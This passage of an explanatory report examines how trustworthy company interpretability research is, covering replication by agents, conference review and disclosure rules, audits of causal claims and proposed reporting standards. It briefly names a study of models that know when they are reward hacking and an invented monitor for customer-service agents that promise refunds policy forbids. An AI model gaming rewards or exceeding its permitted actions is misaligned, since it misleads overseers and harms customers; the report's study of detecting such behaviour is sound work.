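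The study's most useful result is probably its comparison of the full system with weaker versions. The full system agreed with the human experts more than 80% of the time. When the agents couldn't run the code, or saw only the report, agreement fell to about 45% on average, and they tended to mark too many items as failed. A human reviewer who reads only the manuscript has the same limitation, but may be better at judging when to give the benefit of the doubt.

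### Who does the replicating

Agents can also repeat an experiment from scratch. Wang and colleagues tested how well their system, Mechanist, could carry out experiments by having it reproduce 16 published papers. Human experts and Claude Opus 5 graded the attempts separately, and Mechanist was more reliable than Claude Code or an earlier automated scientist. Wang and colleagues were evaluating agents, so they treat a failed reproduction as the agent's fault. Someone auditing the literature might blame the paper instead. The score alone doesn't show which explanation is right, so a person has to examine what went wrong.

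An agent's successful reproduction of a famous paper is hard to interpret, because the model's training data probably included the paper and its results. Bai and colleagues suspected this in the project with the −4.2% circuit, which repeated a well-known study. A less famous paper, or one published after the model's training ended, makes a better test.

People have had little reason to replicate others' research. A successful replication is rarely news, and a failed one can start a quarrel with people who may later review the replicator's papers. Organised efforts such as Second Look Research are still unusual, and many checks come from volunteers like inneratom-ai and Elie or from other companies. One sensible choice in Goodfire's replication of Anthropic's circuit tracing was to use a mechanism that researchers already understood, which made it easy to recognise a wrong circuit that might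 look like a discovery in a new mechanism.

Labour is becoming less of an obstacle to replication. MechEvalAgent takes about an hour to check a human-written project, and Elie would never have had time to run those experiments by hand. Companies can make such checks easier by releasing code, prompts and grading rules along with the result, and they give up little by doing so when the model is already public. For a closed model, the developer would also have to let outsiders run their own experiments on its activations.

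## What peer review and conflict-of-interest disclosure add

The main machine-learning conferences generally don't let reviewers know who wrote or funded a paper, and reviewed papers also have many reporting problems. Both are reasons to doubt Casper's assumption that peer reviewers would have caught the faults he found in Anthropic's SAE paper.

### What reviewers see

Much peer-reviewed interpretability research appears at three conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. All three use double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers don't learn each other's names. NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook* (2026) allows nine pages of main text, plus appendices and anonymised code. Reviewers don't have to read the supplementary material, so they may never open the code. Authors leave out their acknowledgements, where they would normally thank funders. ICML also tells authors to omit grant numbers and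 links to public code repositories.

Anonymity stops reviewers from deferring to a famous laboratory or marking down a company they dislike. It also hides a vendor's authorship from reviewers who would otherwise have checked the paper's baselines more closely. Reviewers can often work out who wrote a paper anyway, since authors may post a preprint under their own names, and only Anthropic's staff and invited outsiders could write about the activations of an unreleased Claude model.

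NeurIPS's *2026 Reviewing Guidelines* ask reviewers whether the evidence supports the claims and whether the authors are honest about weaknesses. A paper about a practical use should also compare its methods with common approaches from outside machine learning. A reviewer who followed this advice would probably have asked Goodfire why its Rakuten comparison left out rule-based software.

NeurIPS has a separate category for negative results, but requires them to be surprising and to change how people think about an important question. If a company found that its method failed a random-weight control on yet another model, the result might be very useful to customers but too predictable for NeurIPS. Conferences therefore share some of the companies' preference for successful results.

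Conferences leave a better record of objections than company blogs do. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers, along with the authors' replies. ICLR reveals who wrote each paper once reviewing ends, including rejected papers. Readers of a company's blog rarely find out what colleagues objected to before a post went up.

### What the checklist would have caught

NeurIPS authors must also complete a 16-question checklist, which reviewers see and NeurIPS publishes with the final paper. Under NeurIPS's *Paper Checklist Guidelines* (2026), authors can usually answer "no" without risking rejection if they give a reason. For example, they may decline to release code because it is proprietary.

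Some of the questions would have helped with the problems in Goodfire's publications. Authors have to describe how they divided their data, which Goodfire's April post on genetic variants didn't do. They also have to confirm that their main claims match their results, which a careful reviewer could have used to challenge Goodfire's claim that its training method "produces a policy that is 58% less likely to hallucinate".

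The questions would not have caught other problems. Goodfire's Alzheimer's post gives confidence intervals, so it would satisfy the question about error bars, although it has no interval for the difference between the two classifiers. No question covers random-weight controls or how many examples the authors looked at before choosing which to print. Authors should disclose whether the whole project, including failed experiments, used more computing than the reported experiments. That would alert readers to unreported work, but an author can answer truthfully without saying what failed.

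NeurIPS accepts that access to closed models may be limited, for instance to registered users, but expects other researchers to have "some path to reproducing or verifying the results". Registered users of Claude can't read its activations, so reviewers of an interpretability paper have to judge whether user access counts as such a path.

### Who has to disclose what

The checklist has no question about money. Conferences have separate rules on it, which differ in timing as much as in content. NeurIPS's *Funding Transparency Statement* covers authors of accepted papers, and NeurIPS had much the same rule in 2020. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* describes an earlier disclosure. ICLR suggests an ethics statement where the authors think one is appropriate. FAccT, a smaller conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, has the strictest of these rules.

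| Conference | When authors disclose | Who sees it before the decision | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | After acceptance | Nobody | Outside funding and financial relationships in the past 36 months |
| ICML 2026 | At submission, then briefly in the final paper | Program chairs and integrity chair | Any financial or other substantive conflict |
| ICLR 2027 | At submission, optional | Reviewers, if the authors include it | Conflicts and sponsorship, among other ethical topics |
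| FAccT 2023 | In the final paper | Nobody | Funding, financial interests, and the role of each funder and employer |

ICML gives an example of a conflict of interest that applies directly to commercial interpretability research: "industry funding for work that evaluates or promotes the funder's product". Its program chairs may share limited details with reviewers if they consider them relevant.

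NeurIPS authors don't have to declare an organisation they already list as their main affiliation. All seven authors of Goodfire's hallucination paper work at Goodfire, so at NeurIPS they could have named the company under the title and left it out of the competing-interest statement. Disclosure reveals more about ties that aren't listed as affiliations, such as a professor's consulting work for a startup. NeurIPS's examples of competing interests include salaries, honoraria and donated hardware, but not shares, which may be an employee's largest financial interest in a startup's success.

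On company research pages the employer is usually obvious, so readers of a Goodfire post know more about the authors' interests than a NeurIPS reviewer would. Other interests are harder to see:

- Readers can't tell whether Rakuten or Mayo Clinic, which Goodfire calls partners, paid for the work.
- Goodfire's replication of circuit tracing tested a method from Anthropic, one of its investors. It isn't clear that NeurIPS would require the authors to mention this, because Anthropic's money went to their employer and not to them. ICML's broader wording probably would.
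- Anthropic's paper on natural language autoencoders includes an audit of a model that Anthropic sells. Anyone can see the interest, but not who in the company had to approve the text.

FAccT's rule would help most with the last of these. It requires authors to describe their employer's role in designing the study, interpreting the data, approving the manuscript and deciding to submit it. A company could add the same few sentences to a blog post without a conference requiring it. ICLR already requires authors in its blog post track to declare any conflicts of interest, positive or negative, with the papers they discuss.

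### An audit of causal claims

*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, May 2026) examines how papers support causal claims. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for an observed effect to show that a named mechanism causes a behaviour. In the false-statements example, suppose that steering along direction *d* makes the model place Lyon in Peru. To conclude that *d* is how the model itself represents falsehood, the researcher has to assume, among other things, that no very different direction would have had the same effect.

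Activation patching, in which researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another, can mislead. Lin and Liu cite a 2024 study by Makelov and colleagues in which patching a direction that seemed to represent a feature changed the model's behaviour as expected, but so did activating a perpendicular direction in the same subspace. The effect was real, but researchers couldn't tell from it which direction the model was using.

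Lin and Liu chose ten papers on circuits, SAEs, probing and causal abstraction, which matches a model's internals to a simple diagram of causes. One person coded each paper on four dimensions:

- **The abstract's claim.** No paper made an explicit causal claim and gave the basis for it. Two made one without a basis, and the other eight only implied causation.
- **Identification assumptions.** No paper had a section devoted to them. Six discussed them partly and four not at all.
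- **Falsifiability.** No paper had a full test that could have refuted its assumptions, but three had a partial one.
- **Substitution.** Five papers used a measure of success, such as the effect of an ablation, in place of stated assumptions. Three did so partly, and two kept the measure and the assumptions clearly apart.

They then had two people code 30 papers independently. Raw agreement was between 57% and 80%, but some agreement happens by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

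*κ* = (*Pₒ* − *Pₑ*) / (1 − *Pₑ*)

where *Pₒ* is the share of papers on which the coders agreed and *Pₑ* is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

| Dimension | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The abstract's claim | 80% | 0.56 |
| Identification assumptions | 57% | 0.26 |
| Falsifiability | 77% | 0.52 |
| Substitution | 77% | 0.43 |

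Judging by the figures, the coders agreed on identification assumptions only slightly more often than the roughly 42% expected by chance. They often disagreed about whether an informal remark on limitations counted as partly stating an assumption. Lin and Liu think this supports their case, because clearly stated assumptions would be easy to recognise. That may be right, but a vague coding rule would produce the same disagreement. Of the 30 papers, 19 had substituted a measure for an assumption if disagreements were resolved in the papers' favour, and 26 if they were resolved the other way.

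Another coder went through the 30 papers and barely agreed with the earlier codes on assumptions (kappa = 0.08). Lin and Liu report this and warn against treating the counts as estimates for the whole field. They have released their codes and the reasons for them, so others can dispute individual entries.

They are less careful about their headline result, that none of the 30 papers contains a dedicated section on identification assumptions. The coders saw only titles, abstracts and details such as the venue and year, which can't show whether a paper has such a section. The finding for the original ten is sounder, because that coder also searched the main text. Probably few of the other papers have such a section, but the larger audit can't establish that none do.

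### Anthropic's papers beside the reviewed ones

Two of the original ten papers appeared on Anthropic's website without conference review. They are the 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet that Casper criticised and a 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues. The other eight appeared at conferences or workshops.

| Code | Anthropic's two papers | Eight reviewed papers |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit causal claim in the abstract | 0 | 2 |
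| Partial discussion of assumptions | 0 | 6 |
| Partial test of assumptions | 0 | 3 |
| Measure fully substituted for assumptions | 2 | 3 |
| Measure partly substituted | 0 | 3 |
| Measure and assumptions kept apart | 0 | 2 |

The reviewed papers look better, but peer review is only one possible reason. A 2023 NeurIPS paper by Conmy and colleagues on automated circuit discovery received the same four codes as the two Anthropic papers, so review doesn't guarantee improvement. The two papers that separated measures from assumptions were both written to expose weaknesses in interpretability methods, and that purpose would have made the researchers careful about the distinction wherever they published.

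Both Anthropic papers are also about SAEs. In the 30-paper audit, all six SAE papers substituted a measure for an assumption even under the more lenient count, compared with two of the seven activation patching papers. The only reviewed SAE paper among the original ten, on transcoders, was coded the same as Anthropic's two except that it partly discussed its assumptions. Much of the apparent advantage of reviewed papers could therefore come from differences between methods.

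Lin and Liu chose the ten papers to cover several methods and include pioneering work. This is a reasonable way to show that a problem occurs in different places, but it can't show how often it occurs in either group. The eight reviewed papers also aren't very independent of each other, since Atticus Geiger is an author of four of them.

Even a random sample of this size would have been too small. Four of the ten papers had no statement of assumptions, and both of Anthropic's were among them. If the venue made no difference, that would happen with probability

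4/10 × 3/9 ≈ 13%

A proper comparison would draw company posts and reviewed papers at random, match them by method and year, and hide their source from the people rating them. If half of the company posts and a quarter of the reviewed papers had a given fault, a sample of about 58 of each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The audit also misidentifies the model studied in one of the two papers that matter most here. Bricken and colleagues studied a small one-layer transformer that Anthropic had trained for the purpose, but Lin and Liu describe them as attributing behaviour to features in GPT-2, an OpenAI model. The mistake doesn't change any of the codes, but it is a reason to recheck them against the paper.

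### Two reviewed explanations of one network

Reviewed papers can also contradict each other. Two papers published at ICML a year apart gave different explanations of how the same kind of small network solves the same mathematical problem.

Five objects have 120 permutations, or ways to reorder them, and doing one after another always gives one of the same 120. A network with one hidden layer receives permutations *a* and *b* and has to name their combination, *ab*. It can learn all 120 × 120 = 14,400 answers.

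Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network uses matrices, which are grids of numbers. Mathematicians can assign each permutation a matrix *ρ*, so that multiplying the matrices has the same effect as combining the permutations:

*ρ*(*a*)*ρ*(*b*) = *ρ*(*ab*)

On this account, the network multiplies the two matrices and then scores every possible answer *c* by

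score(*c*) = tr(*ρ*(*ab*)*ρ*(*c*⁻¹))

where *c*⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes *c*, and tr is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. The score is highest when *c* = *ab*, because *c*⁻¹ then cancels *ab* completely. The evidence looked strong. Scores from just two sets of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's outputs, and the network's error fell by 70% when the researchers kept only that part.

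Stander, Yu and colleagues recreated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and reached a different conclusion. They found that the network's neurons sorted permutations into sets called cosets, such as all those that send object 1 to place 5. Each neuron fires only when the answer is outside its coset, so each firing rules out the permutations in that coset, and enough firings together identify the answer. Apart from one very simple case, they found no evidence that the network multiplied matrices.

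Stander and colleagues argued that most of the earlier evidence fitted the coset explanation equally well. They also ran their own experiments. The network's neurons output zero for any negative input, which loses information. If the coset explanation is right, letting the neurons respond as strongly to negative inputs as to positive ones should reduce the network's error. This change made the already tiny error far smaller, which the matrix explanation doesn't predict.

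In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found a structure that both teams had missed. (This is not the Wu who led AxBench.) In the simplest case, the network has learned five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, and each permutation's matrix moves these points onto one another. A neuron's input depends on where one of the points lands. All the permutations that send that point to the same place produce the same input, which is why Stander and colleagues saw cosets. The input is also a weighted sum of the matrix's entries, which is why Chughtai and colleagues saw matrices. Both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not worked out how the neurons combine to produce the answer.

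Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by using it to prove how accurate a network is. Trying all 14,400 inputs measures the accuracy directly, but a good explanation should make it unnecessary to check every case. Across 100 trained networks, proofs based on the new explanation were about three times faster than trying every input, and they guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks. Proofs based on the coset explanation guaranteed nothing for any of them, although Wu and colleagues point out that a failed proof is only weak evidence against an explanation.

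They also repeated Stander and colleagues' experiments on a network that they knew the coset explanation couldn't fit, and the results went in the same direction. This served as a null control and showed that the experiments were weaker evidence for cosets than they had seemed. About half of the 100 networks don't fit the new explanation well either.

Reviewers could hardly have found the missing structure from a manuscript, because they would have had to redo the analysis. Shared code and cooperation between rivals did more to settle the disagreement. Stander and colleagues thank Chughtai for helpful discussions, and Nanda for telling them not to "hold back for fear of offending" Nanda himself. Money probably did not cause the disagreement, since none of the three papers promotes a product. Stander's team still discloses computing donated by the cloud company CoreWeave, and Wu's team discloses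 grants from two philanthropic funders.

Later accounts of the episode have lost some of its detail. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) uses it to argue for continuous public review after publication. Six of its seven authors list the company Martian as an affiliation. The paper describes the first two papers as "incomparable due to their experimental methodology", but Stander and colleagues had deliberately used the same set-up as the first paper and differed in how they interpreted it. Academic papers with nothing to sell can also drop caveats. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) credits Wu and colleagues with unifying the two accounts, whereas Wu and colleagues claim only a step towards that.

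### Sponsorship in medicine

Medical researchers have measured the effect of sponsorship directly. The best evidence is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a review for Cochrane, an international organisation that pools medical studies. The review combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored drug and device studies with other studies.

| Outcome | Risk ratio, industry against other | 95% confidence interval |
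|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the treatment works | 1.27 | 1.19 to 1.37 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 55 of every 100 independent studies favour the treatment, about 70 of every 100 industry studies do.

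The last row may be the most relevant to peer review. Industry studies did better at blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who received which treatment. The review found no difference on other standard measures of quality, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments. The bias therefore seems to come from something that quality checks don't cover. A company might compare its drug with a poor dose of a rival drug, or start only the trials it expects to favor its drug. Reviewers using a methods checklist would have trouble spotting either practice.

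Interpretability companies similarly choose which baseline to run, which task to show and which customer project to write up. Goodfire's sales pages also omitted the conditions stated in its papers, which resembles the lower agreement between results and conclusions in industry studies.

Even if the medical figure applied to interpretability, readers wouldn't have much reason to dismiss company research. Suppose half of all new methods work. (All these probabilities are invented, but they give the same ratio of 1.27.) Independent studies favour a method 80% of the time if it works and 30% if it doesn't, while company studies do so 90% and 50% of the time. After a favourable result, the chance that the method works is

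independent: 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3) ≈ 73%

company: 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 64%

The company's result is weaker evidence, but it still raises the chance from 50% to 64%.

The effect could easily be larger or smaller in interpretability. Drug companies register many trials in advance, so outsiders can find some that were never published. Interpretability has no comparable registry, which makes unfavourable results easier to hide. But outsiders can test a claim about an open model in days or weeks, as inneratom-ai did with Goodfire's neurons, while repeating a large drug trial takes years. The medical comparison also isn't a clean measure of bias, since drug companies may simply be good at choosing treatments that work. Goodfire could likewise have a high success rate because it picks problems that suit its methods.

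### The missing measurement for AI

No published study appears to have measured whether company funding changes the results of interpretability research. Studies of industry money in AI more broadly have tended to focus on who receives it. Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla's *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), for example, traced technology companies' funding of computer science faculty at four universities. It documents a possible conflict of interest but does not show whether funded researchers reach different conclusions.

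A first study could collect every comparison of SAEs with simpler methods published since 2024. One group of coders would record which method won and another would record the authors' financial interests, without seeing each other's answers. Finding enough companies would be difficult. Very few sell interpretability, and Goodfire publishes so much more than the others that the study might measure Goodfire's habits instead of the effect of sponsorship.

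## Proposed rules for reporting interpretability claims

Several groups of researchers have proposed rules for reporting interpretability results, mostly in 2026. No conference, journal or regulator appears to have adopted any of them. The proposals are not fully independent of one another, because Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford is an author of three of them.

### Stating the claim and its assumptions

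The simplest proposal comes from *Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford University guide for policymakers by Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025). It tells readers to ask what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. Its main example is GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions. A high score supports the claim that a model can answer such questions in biology, physics and chemistry, but not the much broader claim that it reasons like a graduate student.

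Asking these questions would have exposed the problem with Goodfire's sales claim about "outperforming prior biomarker classes" for Alzheimer's disease, since the company had compared fragment length with only two other classes, in 25 people. Salaudeen and colleagues want governments to make developers answer such questions before deploying AI in critical areas such as healthcare.

Causal claims need more than this, because an experiment can match a claim closely and still have another explanation. Lin and Liu, whose audit found few papers that stated their assumptions, propose five requirements:

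1. Say in the abstract whether the paper claims a cause or only an association.
2. If it claims a cause, name the identification strategy, which is the method that is supposed to establish the cause.
3. List the identification assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, run a test that could refute it, show how the conclusions would change without it, or say what finding would count against it.
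5. Discuss how the conclusions change if key assumptions fail.

An author could meet the fourth requirement by saying what would count against each assumption, without ever running a test. In their introduction, Lin and Liu ask authors to test or stress at least one core assumption. A conference that adopted the proposal should use that stricter version.

Lin and Liu apply the rules to a well-known circuit in GPT-2. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The researchers who found the circuit would have had to state three assumptions: that it includes every pathway involved, that patching doesn't switch on parallel pathways, and that the difference between the scores for the two names captures the behaviour. A year later, other researchers raised the problem of parallel pathways. A list of assumptions would have shown researchers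 what to check, though nobody can know whether they would have checked it sooner.

Lin and Liu also offer templates that authors can copy into their papers. Each covers the assumptions, the evidence for them, possible refutations and the consequences of failure. The template for SAEs lists four assumptions, shown here with example tests and consequences.

| Assumption | Meaning | What would count against it | Consequence if it fails |
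|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary basis recoverability | The SAE finds the model's own features, not one of many equally good sets | A larger SAE has features that a smaller one lacks | The named feature may depend on which SAE the researcher trained |
| Feature atomicity | No feature is a mixture of simpler ones | Features break down into those of another SAE | Only part of the feature may cause the effect |
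| Monosemanticity | Each feature stands for one concept | The feature is also active on unrelated text | Steering may change something the label doesn't mention |
| Feature completeness | The SAE captures every feature that matters to the behaviour | The behaviour depends on information the SAE fails to rebuild | The real cause may be missing from the list |

The first two assumptions are already in doubt. Lin and Liu cite a 2025 study by Leask and colleagues in which about a third of the features in a larger SAE were absent from a smaller one, and features of the larger SAE broke down into combinations of the smaller one's. Steering can't settle the doubt about either one. If steering feature 8,113 makes a model get geography wrong, the feature has some causal influence, but it could still be a mixture.

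The rules apply only to causal language, so a company can avoid them by writing that a signal "accompanies" a behaviour, though even that change in wording would be progress. Goodfire would probably have had to change the title *Models know when they're reward hacking*, but the proposal doesn't cover sales pages.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if some test could prove it wrong. The paper counts a claim as reproducible if the method finds the same mechanism across runs and on unfamiliar inputs, which is stricter than rerunning the original code. A predictive claim specifies in advance what the model will do in a new situation.

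They illustrate this with a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish as the masculine "el doctor". Suppose one neuron drives this choice, and all the doctors in the training data are men. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would suggest bias, or to men. Both explanations fit the training data, but they imply different responses to a male nurse. A company that says it has found a "bias neuron" should therefore predict how the neuron will respond to a male nurse before running the test.

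Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods on the three standards, and none meets them all. SAEs fail on reproducibility and probes pass, and both get "maybe" on the other two. Attention maps, which show the words a model gave weight to, fail all three. Concept bottleneck models, which make predictions through concepts chosen by experts, are falsifiable but not predictive. The ratings are judgements about whole families, so they can't replace examining a particular claim. For example, Goodfire tested a prediction well when it had a model write text from a neuron's description and checked whether the neuron fired.

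### Tests that authors couldn't leave out

Zhou and colleagues propose a framework for genomics modeled on clinical trials. Their survey of the field found that most papers showed a few successes from a single method. They want researchers to plan the evaluation first and report failures, as doctors running a trial must report side effects. Their seven guidelines fall into three levels of effort.

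| Effort | What researchers should do |
|---|---|
| Low, and compulsory | Use at least three methods of different kinds and report how far they agree. Compare the results with random scores and, where suitable, shuffled DNA. Fix numerical criteria before looking at the explanations. Report results for the whole test set and say how they chose any examples. |
| Moderate | Hide the letters that the method calls important and compare the effect with hiding random letters. Report separately on different conditions, such as confident and uncertain predictions. |
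| High | Choose laboratory tests by random sampling across high and low scores. Register the choices in advance, include controls and report every result. |

Few studies reach the highest level, as only 2.8% of the surveyed papers used laboratory experiments to check an explanation. The framework suits Goodfire's Alzheimer's work well, because the low-effort rules would have required a second and third way of interpreting the classifier. The high-effort rules would apply to the larger validation that Goodfire says is under way.

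Zhou and colleagues also propose a stopping rule: if methods strongly disagree or do little better than chance, researchers should stop and treat the explanations as unreliable. They don't say how much disagreement is too much, and the rule looks too blunt. In their benchmark the methods agreed poorly on average, yet for the protein CTCF all five usually recovered most of the known binding site. Unless agreement was much better for CTCF than for the other proteins, researchers following the rule would have discarded a correct answer.

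Barez and colleagues propose a more general protocol in their survey. Researchers define the model and behaviour, choose baselines, and vary settings such as the random seed. They must then report five results, even if unfavourable: whether importance scores match real effects, how much of the behaviour the explanation covers, how stable the explanation is, whether the parts it names cause the behaviour, and whether people can use it.

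That last condition matters because the measures can disagree. Two of those for causation are

necessity = 1 − (performance without the circuit / normal performance)

sufficiency = performance with only the circuit running / normal performance

If pathways A and B can each produce the whole behaviour, A has a perfect sufficiency score of 1 but a necessity score of 0. A company that reported only sufficiency could advertise A as the mechanism behind the behaviour. Barez and colleagues also want both scores compared with those of random parts of the same size.

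*Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, by Song, Muhamed and colleagues, proposes that researchers report how similar an SAE's features are when they train it again. Researchers already report how well an SAE rebuilds activations and how few features it uses at once. A customer who builds a fraud monitor on one feature would want to know whether that feature will exist after the next update. But consistency isn't evidence that a feature is meaningful, since SAEs trained on a random network might learn a feature for the word "Tuesday" every time.

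### Would another analyst reach the same answer?

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation, including the system's general logic. Providers might look to circuits for this description. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asks whether a second competent analyst, using the same tool on the same model, would file the same account.

Mahale used GPT-2 small and the Mary-and-John task. He varied seven analysis choices, such as how to ablate a part and which metric to use, and took every option from a published implementation. His preregistered plan had 18,480 combinations. One of the software library's seven search objectives crashed on the library's own standard task, which left 15,840 combinations. Of these, 7,561 yielded a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour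 happens and how many parts it involves.

The most common statement, with 41% of the total, attributed the behaviour to many parts in the early layers. The next, with 28%, attributed it to a few parts in the late layers. To measure the disagreement, Mahale calculates the chance that two randomly chosen combinations lead to different statements:

*F* = 1 − Σ *n*(*n* − 1) / *N*(*N* − 1)

where *n* is the number of combinations behind each statement and *N* is the total. *F* came to 73%. Making everyone use the same metric lowered it to 59%. When Mahale dropped the number of parts from the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, *F* was still 27%. Random circuits of equal size got 38%, so the real ones did carry some information.

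He proposes that a company may file a claim only if the most common statement has a share of at least 1 − *α*, where *α* is the disagreement a regulator will tolerate. Even with *α* at 20%, the 41% share here falls far short of the required 80%. The test would catch a company that tried several reasonable settings and filed the circuit it liked best.

It could also be gamed, because the company decides which settings count as defensible and how detailed the statement is. Different settings more easily lead to the same statement when it is vague. In Mahale's own data, every circuit with at least 5,000 connections led to the same statement, but so did every random circuit of that size. A regulator should therefore refuse any statement that random circuits also lead to. The study covers one small, old model and one task, and over half of the combinations that survived used the same metric. Mahale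 has registered a second study, on a Pythia model, but hadn't run it when he published.

### Review that continues after publication

Lan and colleagues think that a single review before publication isn't enough, and propose a system with three parts. On a public platform, researchers would post criticisms, failed experiments, replications and partial results that don't fit into papers. The community would use these to write guidelines, and would revise the guidelines as evidence changed. Software would track what each claim depends on, down to a particular graph or experiment, so that if one claim turned out to be wrong, people could see which others were in doubt.

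This tracking would have helped with the circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into dog neurons. Anyone relying on that circuit as evidence for superposition could have seen that the whole chain depended on one unreplicated example, and Cammarata's withdrawal would have triggered an alert. The platform would also have kept inneratom-ai's correction to Goodfire's 7.8% figure permanently beside the original, whereas readers now have to come across it on LessWrong.

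Most of the authors are affiliated with Martian. A trusted system for certifying interpretability research could help the company win customers, but it could also expose weaknesses in Martian's own results, and the proposal gives the company no special role. The larger difficulty is that the platform has no users yet. Lan and colleagues hope that public portfolios of reviews will attract them, as reputation does on the programming site Stack Overflow, but they leave open who would govern the system or enforce its guidelines. The survey by Barez and colleagues, which Lan co-wrote, calls the proposal "largely conceptual".

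Software can do some checks without help from the research community. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a program that reads records of AI benchmark results and flags any that lack the settings someone would need to rerun them. For ordinary tests, it looks for the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, and the maximum length of an answer. A similar program could check interpretability papers and company blogs for the layer, the exact SAE and the number of features tried. It could detect missing information but not judge whether a baseline was good.

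### Reporting rules in biology and medicine

Biologists published MIAME, the Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment, in 2001. Microarrays measure the activity of thousands of genes at once, and MIAME lists what other people need to interpret and repeat an experiment. Lan and colleagues cite it as a precedent but don't say how well it worked. In 2009 Ioannidis and colleagues reported trying to repeat analyses from 18 microarray papers in *Nature Genetics*. They reproduced two, partly reproduced six and failed with ten. The most common reason for failure was missing data, even though the journal required authors to deposit their data.

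CONSORT, a checklist for randomised medical trials that dates from 1996, has a somewhat better record. A Cochrane review by Turner and colleagues (2012) compared trials in journals that did and didn't endorse CONSORT. Reporting was more complete in the endorsing journals on 25 of 27 measures, although only five differences were statistically significant. The largest was for allocation concealment, which means hiding the next patient's treatment group from the person enrolling patients. Trials in endorsing journals were 81% more likely to describe it adequately. These results may reflect better journals being more likely to endorse CONSORT, and few of the studies in the review adjusted for differences between journals.

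In an experiment at the journal *PLOS ONE*, Hair and colleagues (2019) randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts about animal research into two groups. The journal required authors in one group to submit a completed ARRIVE checklist, the equivalent of CONSORT for animal studies. None of the 762 accepted papers, in either group, complied fully with the checklist. Requiring a checklist evidently does little if nobody compares it with the paper.

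GRADE, which Lan and colleagues also mention, is a system for people who use research. A panel rates a body of medical evidence from high to very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and the panel lowers the rating for problems such as imprecise results, indirect evidence or signs that researchers left studies unpublished. Hospitals or companies buying interpretability tools could use a similar system without the vendor's permission. Goodfire's Alzheimer's result would get a lower rating for imprecision because it is based on 25 patients.

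### A one-page record for an invented claim

Suppose an invented company, Tarnwell, sells a monitor for customer-service agents. Its website says the monitor "reads your agent's intent and stops 94% of unauthorised refunds". An honest record of the evidence might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | An SAE probe flags replies that promise a refund the customer's policy forbids. English only; association, not cause. |
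| Model | An open model with 8 billion weights, with the exact version and layer. |
| Data | Training: 6,000 chats written by a language model. Test: 400 real replies from customer C, 100 with forbidden promises. Two people labelled every reply and agreed on 93%. |
| Result | Caught 94 of 100 forbidden promises and wrongly flagged 15 of 300 other replies. |
| Baselines and tuning | At the same false-alarm rate, a raw-activation probe caught 92, a fine-tuned text classifier 95 and a list of phrases 71. The SAE probe, raw probe and classifier each got 20 settings, chosen on validation data. The phrase list took an afternoon. |
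| Null control | On 20 copies of the model with random weights, the same procedure caught 78 on average and 84 at best. |
| Uncertainty | 95% confidence interval for the 94%: 88% to 97%. The SAE probe caught five promises that the raw probe missed, and missed three that it caught. |
| Failures | Caught 81 of 100 for customer A and 88 of 100 for customer B. Tarnwell stopped a Spanish trial after catching 31 of 50. |
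| Ablation | Without the feature labelled "intent to mislead", the probe still catches 93. |
| Released materials | Code, probe, training chats and labelling rules, but no customer chats. |
| Funding | Tarnwell paid for the study. All the authors own shares, and customer C got six months free. |
| Checked by | A university group, paid by Tarnwell, reran the code on the released chats. Nobody outside has repeated the customer tests. |

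The evidence doesn't support most of the slogan. The monitor flags replies, but whether they are stopped depends on the customer. The word "intent" is unsupported because the feature with that label makes little difference. The 94% figure comes from the best of three trials. Across all three, the monitor caught 263 of 300, or 88%.

The SAE doesn't clearly help either. It and the raw-activation probe differed on eight of the 100 promises, splitting them five to three, and two equally good probes would split eight promises at least that unevenly about 73% of the time. In the null control, the real model beat all 20 random copies, so its training contributes something, although wording alone accounts for most of the probe's performance.

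This record would be more useful if it also included how common forbidden promises are in practice. They made up a quarter of the test set. If they make up only one in 200 replies in actual use, then 10,000 replies contain 50 of them. A monitor with the advertised performance would catch 47 of these but also flag about 498 harmless replies, so only about 9% of its alarms would be right.

Tarnwell could fairly say that its monitor flagged 88% of forbidden refund promises for three English-language customers, and that a standard text classifier did about as well in the one trial that compared them. That is a weaker advertisement, but a customer with many other things to monitor might still buy the product.

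### False confidence, cost and secrecy

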